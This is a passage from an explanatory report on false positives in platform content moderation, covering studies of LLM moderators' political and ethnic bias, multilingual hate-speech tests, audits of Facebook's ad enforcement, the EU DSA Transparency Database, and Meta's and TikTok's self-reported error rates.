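The systems Fasching and Lelkes tested also disagreed widely on sentences about political groups. Superficially positive sentences about "alt-right members" received an average score of 0.957 from Mistral's service and 0.000 from GPT-4o. For hostile sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. The choice of system could affect how a platform treats praise and criticism of political groups, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

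Language models can label the same text differently depending on its author's party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models label statements about immigration, sometimes adding the name of an Austrian party. Naming the Greens made a positive label more likely, and naming the far-right FPÖ made it less likely. Party names had shifted human coders' labels in the same directions, but they appeared to affect the models more. The models judged each statement's position, not whether to remove it, so the result gives no false positive rate. It is still relevant to moderation because the LLM reviewer that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta can receive an account's name and biography along with the post, and a candidate's biography usually names a party.

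*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) comes closer to testing moderation. It found that four language models changed some of their hate speech verdicts when signs of the speaker's ethnicity were added to English text. How often the verdicts changed depended on the ethnicity, the kind of sign and the size of the model.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented people. They then told the models to play the most politically extreme of these characters while judging whether text and memes were hateful. Overall accuracy barely changed, but characters with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. In larger models, characters on the same political side agreed more with each other. On a task about political targets, the characters tended to defend their own perspective.

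Platforms have no obvious reason to tell a moderation model to play a political extremist, so the experiment shows how far a model can be pushed, not how far any deployed model leans. It also shows testers that accuracy can stay stable while the model changes whose posts it flags, as happened with dialect. To measure that shift for politicians, a study would need matched harmless posts from several parties, with the party names swapped, and a count of wrong flags for each party. None of these three studies does that.

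### Malayalam and other Indian languages

Most of these tests are in English, and they can't simply be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck to ten languages but dropped its tests of reclaimed slurs and of harmless words that double as slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. It also had to redesign the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Festival greetings raise similar problems, since the phrases a model could misclassify differ between languages.

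Tamil has better coverage than Malayalam, its close relative. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) ran a dozen language models on functional tests in several Southeast Asian languages, including Tamil. On direct threats in Tamil, Google's Gemini was right 99 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 77 per cent. On implicit insults, Gemini scored 93 per cent and DeepSeek 29 per cent. These tests used hateful sentences, so a model that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. The results show that quality varies widely in Tamil, but not which models would wrongly flag a Tamil greeting. Some tests are also tiny. Accuracy on Tamil slurs moves in steps of one-eighth, which suggests that the test has only eight sentences.

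The Indian classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues evaluated on tweets were specific to Bengali, English, Kannada, Marathi and Tamil, with none for Malayalam. A 2025 competition on detecting hate in Dravidian languages did include Malayalam. One entry, *cantnlp@DravidianLangTech2025* (2025), classified speech recordings by their sounds. It had promising results in development but did poorly on the final test. Because it worked on speech and deliberately used no large language models, its result is weak evidence of how a current LLM reviewer would treat a written Onam greeting.

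Testing a moderation system on Malayalam greetings would take little computing time. Majumdar and colleagues' setup for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that speed, 1,000 greetings would take about 20 minutes, and the 30,000 needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about ten hours. It would be harder to collect genuine greetings, in both scripts and with their pictures, and to find Malayalam speakers to confirm that they are harmless.

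### What these tests leave out

Outside researchers can rarely test the system a platform uses. They test a public model with instructions they wrote, while the platform may have retrained the model on its own data and chosen a different threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a Perspective score above 50 per cent as a flag, so their figures would not apply to a site that acts only on scores above 90 per cent. Only the company can test the system on its own traffic, as Meta says it does before replacing older tools.

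Test sets contain a much higher proportion of hate than real platforms do, because researchers need enough of it to measure detection. A model's precision is therefore usually much higher in a test than it would be on a platform. Detection and false positive rates from tests apply better to platforms, but only if the harmless posts in the test resemble real ones. Generated sentences such as "I love immigrants" do not, because they lack the emoji, hashtags, family photographs and jokes about firecrackers that real posts can contain.

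Researchers also usually test each post alone. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give their models the conversation around a post or the pages it linked to, and that detecting spam would require data on activity across the platform. These tests therefore can't predict whether a mass greeting will exceed a spam limit, or when a security system will suspend an account, as Meta's did with No Kings.

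## Audits and surveys by outside researchers

Outside researchers can't run Meta's moderation software, but they can observe its effects on real content. This is easiest with advertisements because Facebook's Ad Library, a public website, lists every ad that a page is currently running. Researchers who copy the listings each day can see which ads Facebook later takes down.

### Facebook's search for undeclared political advertisements

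*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) covers July 2020 to February 2021, a period that included the US presidential election. In many countries, Facebook required advertisers to confirm their identity and to declare any advertisement about elections, politics or social issues. If it detected an undeclared one, it took the advertisement down and kept a copy in its archive. The team collected 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 pages and checked them again after 14 days to see which Facebook had marked as political.

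To measure how often Facebook was right, the team drew a random sample of 300 US advertisements that Facebook had detected as political and another 300 that advertisers had declared as political. Three of the researchers judged each one by Facebook's definition of a political advertisement rather than their own. They then met to correct simple mistakes, such as a missed reference to a politician, and recorded a disagreement where they found the definition too ambiguous.

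Of the 300 detected advertisements, 166 (55 per cent) were not political, 65 were political and 69 remained in dispute. The team estimated Facebook's precision at 45 per cent by counting every disputed advertisement as a correct detection. If all of these were mistakes, precision would be only 22 per cent. Advertisers judged their own material much better. In the other sample of 300, they had needlessly declared only 10 advertisements as political.

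The researchers attributed only six of the 166 mistakes to a likely keyword match, although people who lose a harmless advertisement often suspect a forbidden word. One of the six involved a shop called "Mayors". Another 42 mistakes concerned Covid-19 or health. The largest group, 73, advertised ordinary products and services, and the team often couldn't tell why Facebook had misclassified them. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's invitation to look at new models and prices.

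The 55 per cent figure applies only to the United States, because the researchers labelled only advertisements whose context they could interpret. They assumed the same rate everywhere to estimate about 40,000 mistakes worldwide within the 14-day window. They compared countries only on missed advertisements. Among pages with a clear political purpose, Facebook missed 0.85 per cent of undeclared advertisements in the US and up to 45 per cent elsewhere.

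Although 55 per cent of the detections were wrong, the false positive rate was low. Facebook wrongly marked an estimated 40,000 of about 29.6 million non-political advertisements as political, or roughly 14 in every 10,000. The rate for Facebook as a whole is probably lower, since one wrongly marked advertisement was enough for a page to be included in the study.

These figures are out of date because they describe the software of 2020, and Meta has since moved much of its reviewing to language models. An earlier count by Edelson and other colleagues, covering May 2018 to June 2019, put the share of wrong detections at 79 per cent, so the rate may already have been falling.

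### Posting harmless advertisements as a test

Le Pochat and colleagues could not see advertisements that Facebook rejected before publication. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, avoided this problem by submitting their own. Between 17 September and 10 October 2018, seven volunteers tried to place 477 harmless advertisements on Facebook and Google. Some promoted parades for Veterans Day, a US public holiday that fell five days after that year's midterm elections. Others promoted national parks, or music albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate.

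Google published all 239 ads. Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2 per cent, under its election policy. Nine of the ten were for parks or parades and one was for an album, so civic subjects led to more blocks than the surname alone did. The volunteers appealed two of the blocks, and Facebook reversed both.

The 4.2 per cent false positive rate comes from advertisements built to resemble political ones, so it would overstate the risk to an ordinary festival sale. Some of the labels are also debatable, because the park advertisements urged people to visit before climate change destroyed the place, and Facebook's policy covered social issues. Facebook changed its rules in 2019 to accommodate government advertising, though Matias and colleagues could not confirm that their study had influenced the change.

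### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the largest public source on the moderation of ordinary posts. Platforms must send it the reasons that the Digital Services Act requires them to give users for their moderation decisions. The database opened in September 2023, and anyone can download its records.

A record lists the platform, the type of restriction, its legal or contractual ground, a category of violation, the type of content, the countries affected, and the dates of the post and the decision. It also shows whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. It doesn't include the post or its web address. The law doesn't require platforms to supply the language of the content, and none of the eight platforms studied in *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) did so.

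If Facebook removed a Christmas greeting in Portugal and an advertisement for fake sunglasses as spam on the same afternoon, the two records could be identical. Nobody could tell from them that removing the greeting was a mistake, because they don't include the wording of the posts. This omission is partly deliberate. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examines the record format, notes that a public database must exclude personal data. The notice sent to the user may contain more detail, but researchers rarely see it.

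The records in the EU's DSA Transparency Database are more useful for studying automation, although platforms fill in the fields differently. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million records from the database's first four months and found that software had made the vast majority of decisions. More than half of those records came from TikTok, so the overall share mostly reflects one company. Totals for the entire database are an even poorer guide to the moderation of posts, because they include hundreds of millions of removals of Google Shopping product listings each month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*.

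*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million records from the second half of 2025 with the reports that the platforms publish about themselves. The counts below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report | How the database describes the decisions |
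|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% partly automated |
| X | None | 20.9 million | Almost all its records manual |

Meta's own reports describe extensive automatic removal on Facebook, but Facebook's entries in the database, taken literally, would mean that software alone never removed a greeting. The two sources nearly agreed when Trujillo and colleagues counted partly automated decisions as automated, so Meta probably labels as "partly automated" in the database what its reports call automated. X's entries are harder to explain, because X recorded almost every decision as manual and as made on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

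The database's categories are also vague. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that the catch-all categories overlap with the specific ones, and that the categories fit platforms' rules poorly. Companies may therefore choose the vaguest category because the form is hard to fill in accurately, as well as to avoid scrutiny.

A sudden fault might still appear as a jump in the daily count. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for such changes in 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. They found no marked change in moderation, and could connect only one of the eight sharpest spikes to the elections with any confidence. That spike came on 11 September, when LinkedIn removed a batch of comments, most of them about 45 days old, and filed them under a category for harm to civic debate or elections.

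A stable number of records is weak evidence that campaign posts were not wrongly removed. Facebook submitted 260 million records over those eight months, about 1.06 million a day. If a fault had wrongly removed 5,000 campaign posts every day, the daily count would have risen by about half a per cent, well within its normal variation.

### Unequal sanctions and political bias

Complaints that platforms favour one political side usually start from a difference in penalties, which can be large. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the first group and 4.5 per cent of the second, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*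 (2024), which summarises the team's paper in *Nature*.

The team then checked which news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people separately rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A rule against such links would therefore have penalised the Trump group more, even if Twitter had applied it without regard to politics. The team found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

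The reasoning applies to any rule that one group breaks more often. In a hypothetical example, supporters of two parties each write 10,000 posts, and 800 posts from party A's supporters and 200 from party B's break a rule. The platform catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly removes 1 in 1,000 harmless posts. It removes about 729 posts from A's supporters and 190 from B's, even though it wrongly removes harmless posts from both groups at the same rate.

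If the platform were biased against B and wrongly removed 1 in 100 of its supporters' harmless posts, removals from B's side would rise to about 278, still far fewer than the 729 from A's. Yet B's harmless posts would be ten times as likely as A's to be removed. Total removals can therefore mislead in either direction, so a test for bias in mistakes has to compare how often each side's harmless posts are removed.

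Mosleh's team concluded that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, but said their analysis does not rule bias out. They did not compare Trump and Biden supporters who had shared equally many low-quality links, which would be a closer test. The nine months they studied also included January 2021, when Twitter permanently suspended Trump, so some of the suspensions may have had little to do with news links.

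Critics can accept these findings and still object to the rule, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation. The American magazine Reason took up this objection. The politically balanced raters weaken it, though an average across a balanced panel can hide disagreement between the two political sides. Ratings of whole sites are also crude, because an unreliable site can publish a true story.

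*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. In this system, X users attach corrections to posts, and a note needs agreement from a diverse set of users. The notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Biased fact-checkers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but uneven attention remains possible because the people who write notes choose which posts to examine.

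Rules against toxic posts might affect liberals more than conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. A platform that enforced misinformation rules more vigorously than toxicity rules would penalise more conservatives, and one with the opposite priorities might penalise more liberals, even if neither made a biased decision about any post. The strongest argument that moderation is politically biased therefore concerns which rules a company writes and how much effort it puts into enforcing each, and comparing users' behaviour can't settle the question.

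Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* found little empirical evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives, drawing partly on a 2021 review by New York University's business school. It also argued that automated systems cannot understand a user's political affiliation. That argument is now outdated because language models can, and tests have shown that some label the same statement differently when told its author's party.

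Matias and colleagues compared how Facebook treated harmless advertisements that could have passed for left-leaning or right-leaning. Facebook blocked ten, of which seven could have passed for left-leaning and three for right-leaning. If both sides' advertisements were equally likely to be blocked, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three, so the team rightly reported no evidence of bias. The study was also small, with about 120 advertisements from each side. If Facebook really blocked 5.9 per cent of the left-leaning advertisements and 2.5 per cent of the right-leaning ones, as the counts roughly imply, researchers would need about 540 from each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

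That design is much better suited to the question than any list of incidents, including the restrictions on No Kings and Lula's campaign. But advertisements go through a separate review process, so even a large study of this kind would be weak evidence of how a platform treats ordinary posts.

### Which users report removals

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 American adults for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, recruiting extra transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives. They asked respondents whether, in the past year, a site had taken down their content or account for reasons they disagreed with.

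Twenty-nine per cent of respondents reported losing content and 12 per cent reported losing an account. Among conservatives, 34 per cent reported losing content, compared with 25 per cent of moderates and 30 per cent of liberals. Transgender people reported losing content at the highest rate, 46 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of people who were not transgender or non-binary. Black respondents did not report losing content at a statistically significantly higher rate than white respondents, but 16 per cent reported losing an account, compared with 10 per cent of white respondents.

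A second survey asked what content people had lost, and the team analysed 207 answers from conservative, transgender and Black respondents. Among the 70 conservatives, 14 described content that the researchers judged clearly false. Among the 66 transgender respondents, 14 said a site had removed something as adult content although it appeared to follow the rules, such as educational material about surgery. One had lost videos of cats playing. Black respondents more often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice. In each group, between 21 and 24 per cent of people reported losing explicitly political content.

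According to these descriptions, conservatives' removals were more often correct under the sites' rules, and transgender users' removals were more often false positives. But the researchers had to judge most posts from a sentence or two of description and could not check them against platforms' logs. They also disclosed that they were all politically liberal. One post they discuss under misinformation predicted that 2 per cent of children returning to school would catch Covid-19. It is hard to tell whether that was false or a forecast without the post and its date.

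The question skews the results, because people who accept that their post broke the rules won't report its removal, but people who believe the false claim they posted will. About 23 per cent of those who lost content also blamed volunteer moderators, who run communities on sites such as Reddit, so not every removal was the platform's decision.

Evidence from inside a company would be more convincing than outside research. In 2019, Facebook's researchers found that a proposed system for Instagram would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50 per cent more often than white users'. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, the Facebook researchers' superiors halted the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

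### The problem of vanished evidence

When a platform removes a post, the public can no longer see the text that would show whether the removal was a mistake. Platforms check posts on upload, so some are removed before anyone else can copy them. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million advertisements aimed at the US between 1 March and election day because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. Le Pochat and colleagues could study only the 72,678 advertisements that Facebook detected worldwide after they had started running. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 3.3 million were not political, such as advertisements for cars.

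Researchers who collect posts every day and note which ones disappear miss any post removed before they collect it. They can also mistake an author's own deletion for moderation, as when someone deletes a greeting to correct a spelling mistake. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024), in *(In)visible moderation*, instead observed communities on Reddit and the streaming site Twitch, because moderation is largely invisible once content is gone. Observation preserves the context, but a few researchers can follow only a few communities.

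Reduced reach is harder to study than removal because the post stays up and a small audience can have ordinary causes. Researchers could post matched greetings from many pairs of accounts and compare their average reach, but a platform might treat the experiment as spam. The EU database records some demotions, but its entries don't link to the posts, so users can't find the entry for their own post.

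Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers a more direct route by giving approved researchers a right to request data from platforms. According to research reviewed by Trujillo and colleagues, researchers have faced substantial obstacles in getting this access. A fairly narrow request would be enough to study holiday greetings. It would cover every post naming a given festival that the platform acted on during one week, the notice sent for each post, and a random sample of the festival posts it left alone, to calculate a false positive rate.

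## What platforms report about their own error rates

Platforms keep records that outside researchers lack, including the text of posts they removed and all the posts they left up. Since the end of 2024, Meta has used its records to publish several estimates of how often it removes posts by mistake. TikTok and other large platforms also have to file accuracy figures under EU law.

### Meta's estimates, December 2024 to June 2026

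Meta first acknowledged its errors without giving a rate. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Nick Clegg (2024), its president of global affairs, conceded that "our error rates are too high" and that Meta too often took down harmless posts. He also told reporters that the company had removed too much during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Daviscourt's *Meta admits to 'unfairly' removing 'harmless content' from Facebook*. Those removals were partly a different problem, because Meta's pandemic rules were themselves very strict, and the figures below count only mistakes in applying the rules.

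In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day, so even one in ten would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks, as Meta noted when it repeated the figure in May. Later figures cover different places and periods.

| Published | Period | What Meta reported | Where |
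|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2024 | 10 to 20% of removals may have been mistakes | Not specified |
| May 2025 | Late 2024 to March 2025 | Mistakes cut in half | US |
| August 2025 | Since the effort began | Weekly mistakes cut by more than 75% | US |
| December 2025 | July to September 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals and under 13% of Instagram removals were mistakes | Worldwide |
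| March 2026 | October to December 2025 | Little change, apart from a brief doubling | Worldwide |
| Second half of 2026 | To the end of June 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals and 8% of Instagram removals were mistakes | Worldwide |

The 75 per cent cut reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) is in the number of mistakes, which can fall without removals becoming more accurate. If a company goes from removing 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, to removing 250, 50 of them wrongly, its mistakes fall by 75 per cent but one removal in five is still wrong.

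Some of Meta's improvement probably came from removing less content, since the company reported fewer removals in a range of policy areas in early 2025. But it also took steps that should have made the remaining removals more accurate. Meta audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

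The worldwide figures are less clear evidence of progress. Facebook's error share was just under 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, close to the bottom of the range Meta had estimated for December 2024. This could reflect a large improvement or almost none, depending on where in the range the company started and how it treated spam. Instagram later improved more clearly, with its share of wrong removals falling from nearly 13 per cent to about 8 per cent in nine months, while Facebook's barely moved.

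Meta estimated that it wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is about 570,000 a day. Meta described this as less than 0.1 per cent of everything people produced. With hundreds of billions of items that quarter, the share was at most about 0.026 per cent, or 1 in 3,800. Neither the count nor the share is a good guide to the risk for a holiday greeting, which depends on its language and how closely it resembles spam.

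Spam also dominates the averages. Meta reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. As a hypothetical example, if Facebook removed 365 million items in a quarter, 300 million of them as spam, then error rates of 10 per cent overall and 5 per cent for spam would mean that about a third of the non-spam removals were mistakes. The real error rate for non-spam removals could be much lower, or the errors could be concentrated in spam, which would be worse for people who send the same greeting to many groups.

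Meta's own reviewers label the samples behind these figures, judging each post by Meta's rules. Two people may review the same post, with a third to break ties. Meta acknowledges that the method covers most but not all enforcement actions. The method is supposed to produce a range that reflects sampling error, but the headline figures are single numbers such as "around 91%", so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook's small gain is larger than that error.

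The figures also cover only pieces of content, so they leave out suspended accounts, such as that of No Kings. The count of wrong removals excludes labels and reduced reach. The latest figures stop at the end of June 2026, before the removals in Keralam and the autumn's campaign suspensions. Clegg made his admission in a review of elections, but none of the headline figures since then separates political posts from the rest.

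The brief doubling is the only sign in these reports of a sudden failure like the one Meta blamed for the Keralam removals. Meta attributed it to a bug and said it lasted a very short time. If the bug lasted one day and the usual rate was the same as in the previous quarter, it caused more than half a million extra wrong removals. Meta did not say when the bug occurred or which posts it affected, so it can't be tied to Diwali or Christmas, which both fell in that quarter.

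### What happened after Meta loosened its filters

As part of its January 2025 changes, Meta kept searching actively for illegal and severe violations but decided to rely more on user reports for lesser ones. Critics of the changes expected Meta to make fewer mistakes by letting more harmful posts through. The main public evidence on whether they were right is prevalence, which Meta measures as the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts.

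It stayed much the same in most policy areas. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing such posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
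| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better reviewer training, which changed how samples were labelled |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta accepted that loosening its filters contributed to the increase in the first half of 2025, and said in August that it had taken steps to limit the rise. The larger jump in the third quarter may mostly reflect a change in measurement. If reviewers had learned to recognise more violations, the earlier figures were too low and the real increase was smaller than it looks. The fall at the end of the year, after Meta adjusted its software, at least suggests that users' exposure depends on how strictly the software filters.

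Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, when the reviewers' new training affected this figure as well. Because Facebook has billions of users, even one extra view in every 10,000 adds up to a large number of views.

Prevalence may understate the effect for two reasons. First, Meta narrowed its hate speech rules at about the same time, as Engadget noted, so posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. Second, Meta said its early reductions in mistakes were in the United States. If the filters were loosest there, a figure for the whole of Facebook would dilute the effect.

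However, the increase was much smaller than some critics feared. By Meta's figures, wrong removals in the US fell by more than three-quarters. People who care mainly about lost greetings and campaign posts may think this was worth the increase, though those who care mainly about bullying might reasonably disagree. Because of that concern, Meta partly exempted teenagers from the change by continuing to hide bullying from them automatically.

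### The claim that language models make fewer mistakes

According to heise's summary of a Financial Times report, language models had taken over half of human review requests by June 2026, and Meta wanted them to handle at least 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of that shift to 2025, so the two summaries differ on its speed.

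To justify the change, Meta (2026) reported that in tests, the newer enforcement systems it announced in March caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta said the systems also stopped about 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 per cent. It said they work in the languages of 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

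These examples concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not satire, campaign speech or religious greetings. A moderation system can also cover a language without being accurate in it.

Meta later said more broadly that its language models make, on average, 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times and repeated them to the Guardian in November as the results of its "latest tests", according to Dupré. Between the two statements, or not long before, Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Either the two rounds of testing gave identical results or Meta was repeating older figures.

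A relative figure is hard to use without the rate it starts from. A 13 per cent improvement would cut reviewers' wrong decisions from 2 posts in 100 to 1.7, or from 30 in 100 to 26. Even if the improvement had applied to every wrong removal Meta counted in the third quarter of 2025, including those made without a human reviewer, about 46 million would have remained.

The effect on harmless posts also depends on what Meta means by "mistakes". Suppose human reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 1,200 break a rule. They correctly remove 900, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that finds 10 per cent more violations and makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes would correctly remove 990 posts and miss 210. If "mistakes" means only wrong removals, the model makes 87, compared with the reviewers' 100. If it means all wrong decisions, the model makes 348, compared with the reviewers'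 400. Of those 348, 210 are missed violations and 138 are wrong removals, over a third more than the reviewers made.

Meta's reference to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content" and its March promise of fewer "over-enforcement mistakes" both fit the count of wrong removals better. But the statement didn't define the term, and its meaning determines whether owners of harmless posts gain or lose.

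An average can also hide a language or type of post in which the models do worse. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 5 per cent of posts in every language, and models make them on 3 per cent in the languages that supply 80 per cent of the posts. The models could then get 9.75 per cent wrong in the other languages, nearly twice the human rate, and still make 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. A similar pattern may well exist across policy areas. If the models make 60 per cent fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation but only 13 per cent fewer on average, the average gain elsewhere must be below 13 per cent and might be negative. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

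Meta's choice to compare its models with people also matters, because software already made most of Facebook's removals and people mainly saw the cases it could not settle. Hurried contractors are easy to outperform on those posts. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, which would raise their scores in any test that treated similar decisions as correct.

Facebook's nudity figures are better evidence that language models improve enforcement. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Precision held at about 91 per cent over the same period, so the models do not seem to have caught more nudity simply by removing more content indiscriminately.

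Meta said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same violations as the enforcement models, prevalence would seem to fall. Meta could show the size of this effect by publishing two prevalence figures for one quarter, one based only on human labels and one using the AI tools.

### What Meta's employees said

Unnamed Meta employees told the Financial Times that the rollout of the models was too fast. According to The Decoder, one said the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from others, and that there was not enough oversight for such a rapid change. Employees also complained that Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed, a criticism the company rejected, heise reports. Some saw the expected savings of billions of dollars a year as the main motive. Meta disputes this and says its aim is better enforcement.

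The employees who spoke to the Guardian in November were more worried about what happens after a mistake. One had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially with a complicated case. The employees also thought the systems were weakest in languages other than English.

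Summaries of the Guardian's article differ on how many staff the teams have lost. Dupré writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds, which could leave only a third. Some employees also suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious moderation decisions.

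Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims that it enforces them based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". It also cited the 13 per cent figure.

Unnamed insiders may give a skewed account. People whose teams are shrinking have reasons to dislike the software replacing them, and staff who handle complaints see failures all day and rarely see the posts that the models judged correctly. But insiders can see internal decisions that outsiders can't, and employees who spoke to two newspapers months apart described much the same problem. Meta could easily answer their complaint about missing measurements by publishing error rates for each language and policy area.

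Their account is consistent with Meta's test results. A model can be somewhat better than a contractor on average and still block thousands of harmless Malayalam posts. If Meta has dismissed the people who used to notice such patterns, each error will last longer, and a test of the model alone would not measure the delay.

### TikTok, YouTube and X under EU law

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, must break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown could help test the complaint about languages other than English for languages such as Portuguese or Polish, but not for Malayalam, Turkish or Hindi, which are not official EU languages.

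In its report for the second half of 2025, TikTok said later checks had confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions as correct, according to Global Dating Insights. The implied error rate of 2.4 per cent is not directly comparable with Meta's 9 per cent for Facebook, because TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's covers most decisions, human and automated, worldwide. The two companies also judge different kinds of content by different rules.

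The content counted can also change from one report to the next. TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) and about 104 million in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026). It started counting comments between the two reports, which probably explains much of the increase. If short spam comments are easier to judge than videos, adding tens of millions of them would improve the accuracy figure even if TikTok judged videos exactly as before.

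Software alone made 94.1 per cent of TikTok's removals in the EU in the first half of 2026. If 2.4 per cent of those were wrong, as in the previous half-year, TikTok wrongly removed around 2.3 million items. It also had fewer moderators to catch these errors, with 3,738 for the region compared with 6,354 in October 2024.

Platforms' error rates are hard to compare mainly because the Act does not define "error". Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. A hundred users appeal, and the platform restores 30 posts. If the platform audits a random sample of its removals, it will find an error rate of about 9 per cent. If it counts only the decisions it reversed, the rate is 3 per cent, which leaves out the 60 wrongly removed posts that it never restored. If it divides reversals by appeals, the rate is 30 per cent. All three figures would be accurate, so one platform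 could report 3 per cent and another 9 per cent even if their systems were identical.

TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8 per cent, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is twice the error rate it reported for automated decisions in the EU. The European Commission found that users who appealed won 30 per cent of the time across all platforms in the EU, but people who appeal are much more likely than others to have lost a harmless post.

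Platforms also differ in which decisions they count as automated, as Facebook's and X's entries in the EU's public database showed. If X really makes almost every decision manually, an error rate for its automated tools would cover very little of its moderation, and if it doesn't, it is unclear which decisions the rate would cover. On YouTube, removing a long video and removing a one-line comment each count as one decision, so a low error rate on comments could hide a much higher one on videos.

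A fair comparison would need the same auditors to take random samples from each platform, judge them by that platform's written rules, and report results separately for videos, comments and advertisements in each language. This would cost very little for a few hundred posts per platform, but auditors would need access to the removed posts.

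## How wrong removals are appealed and corrected

People who lose a harmless post usually have to appeal to get it back. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also lets them take the dispute to an outside body. Audits can count wrong removals, but they may not correct most of them.

### From the notice to the second review

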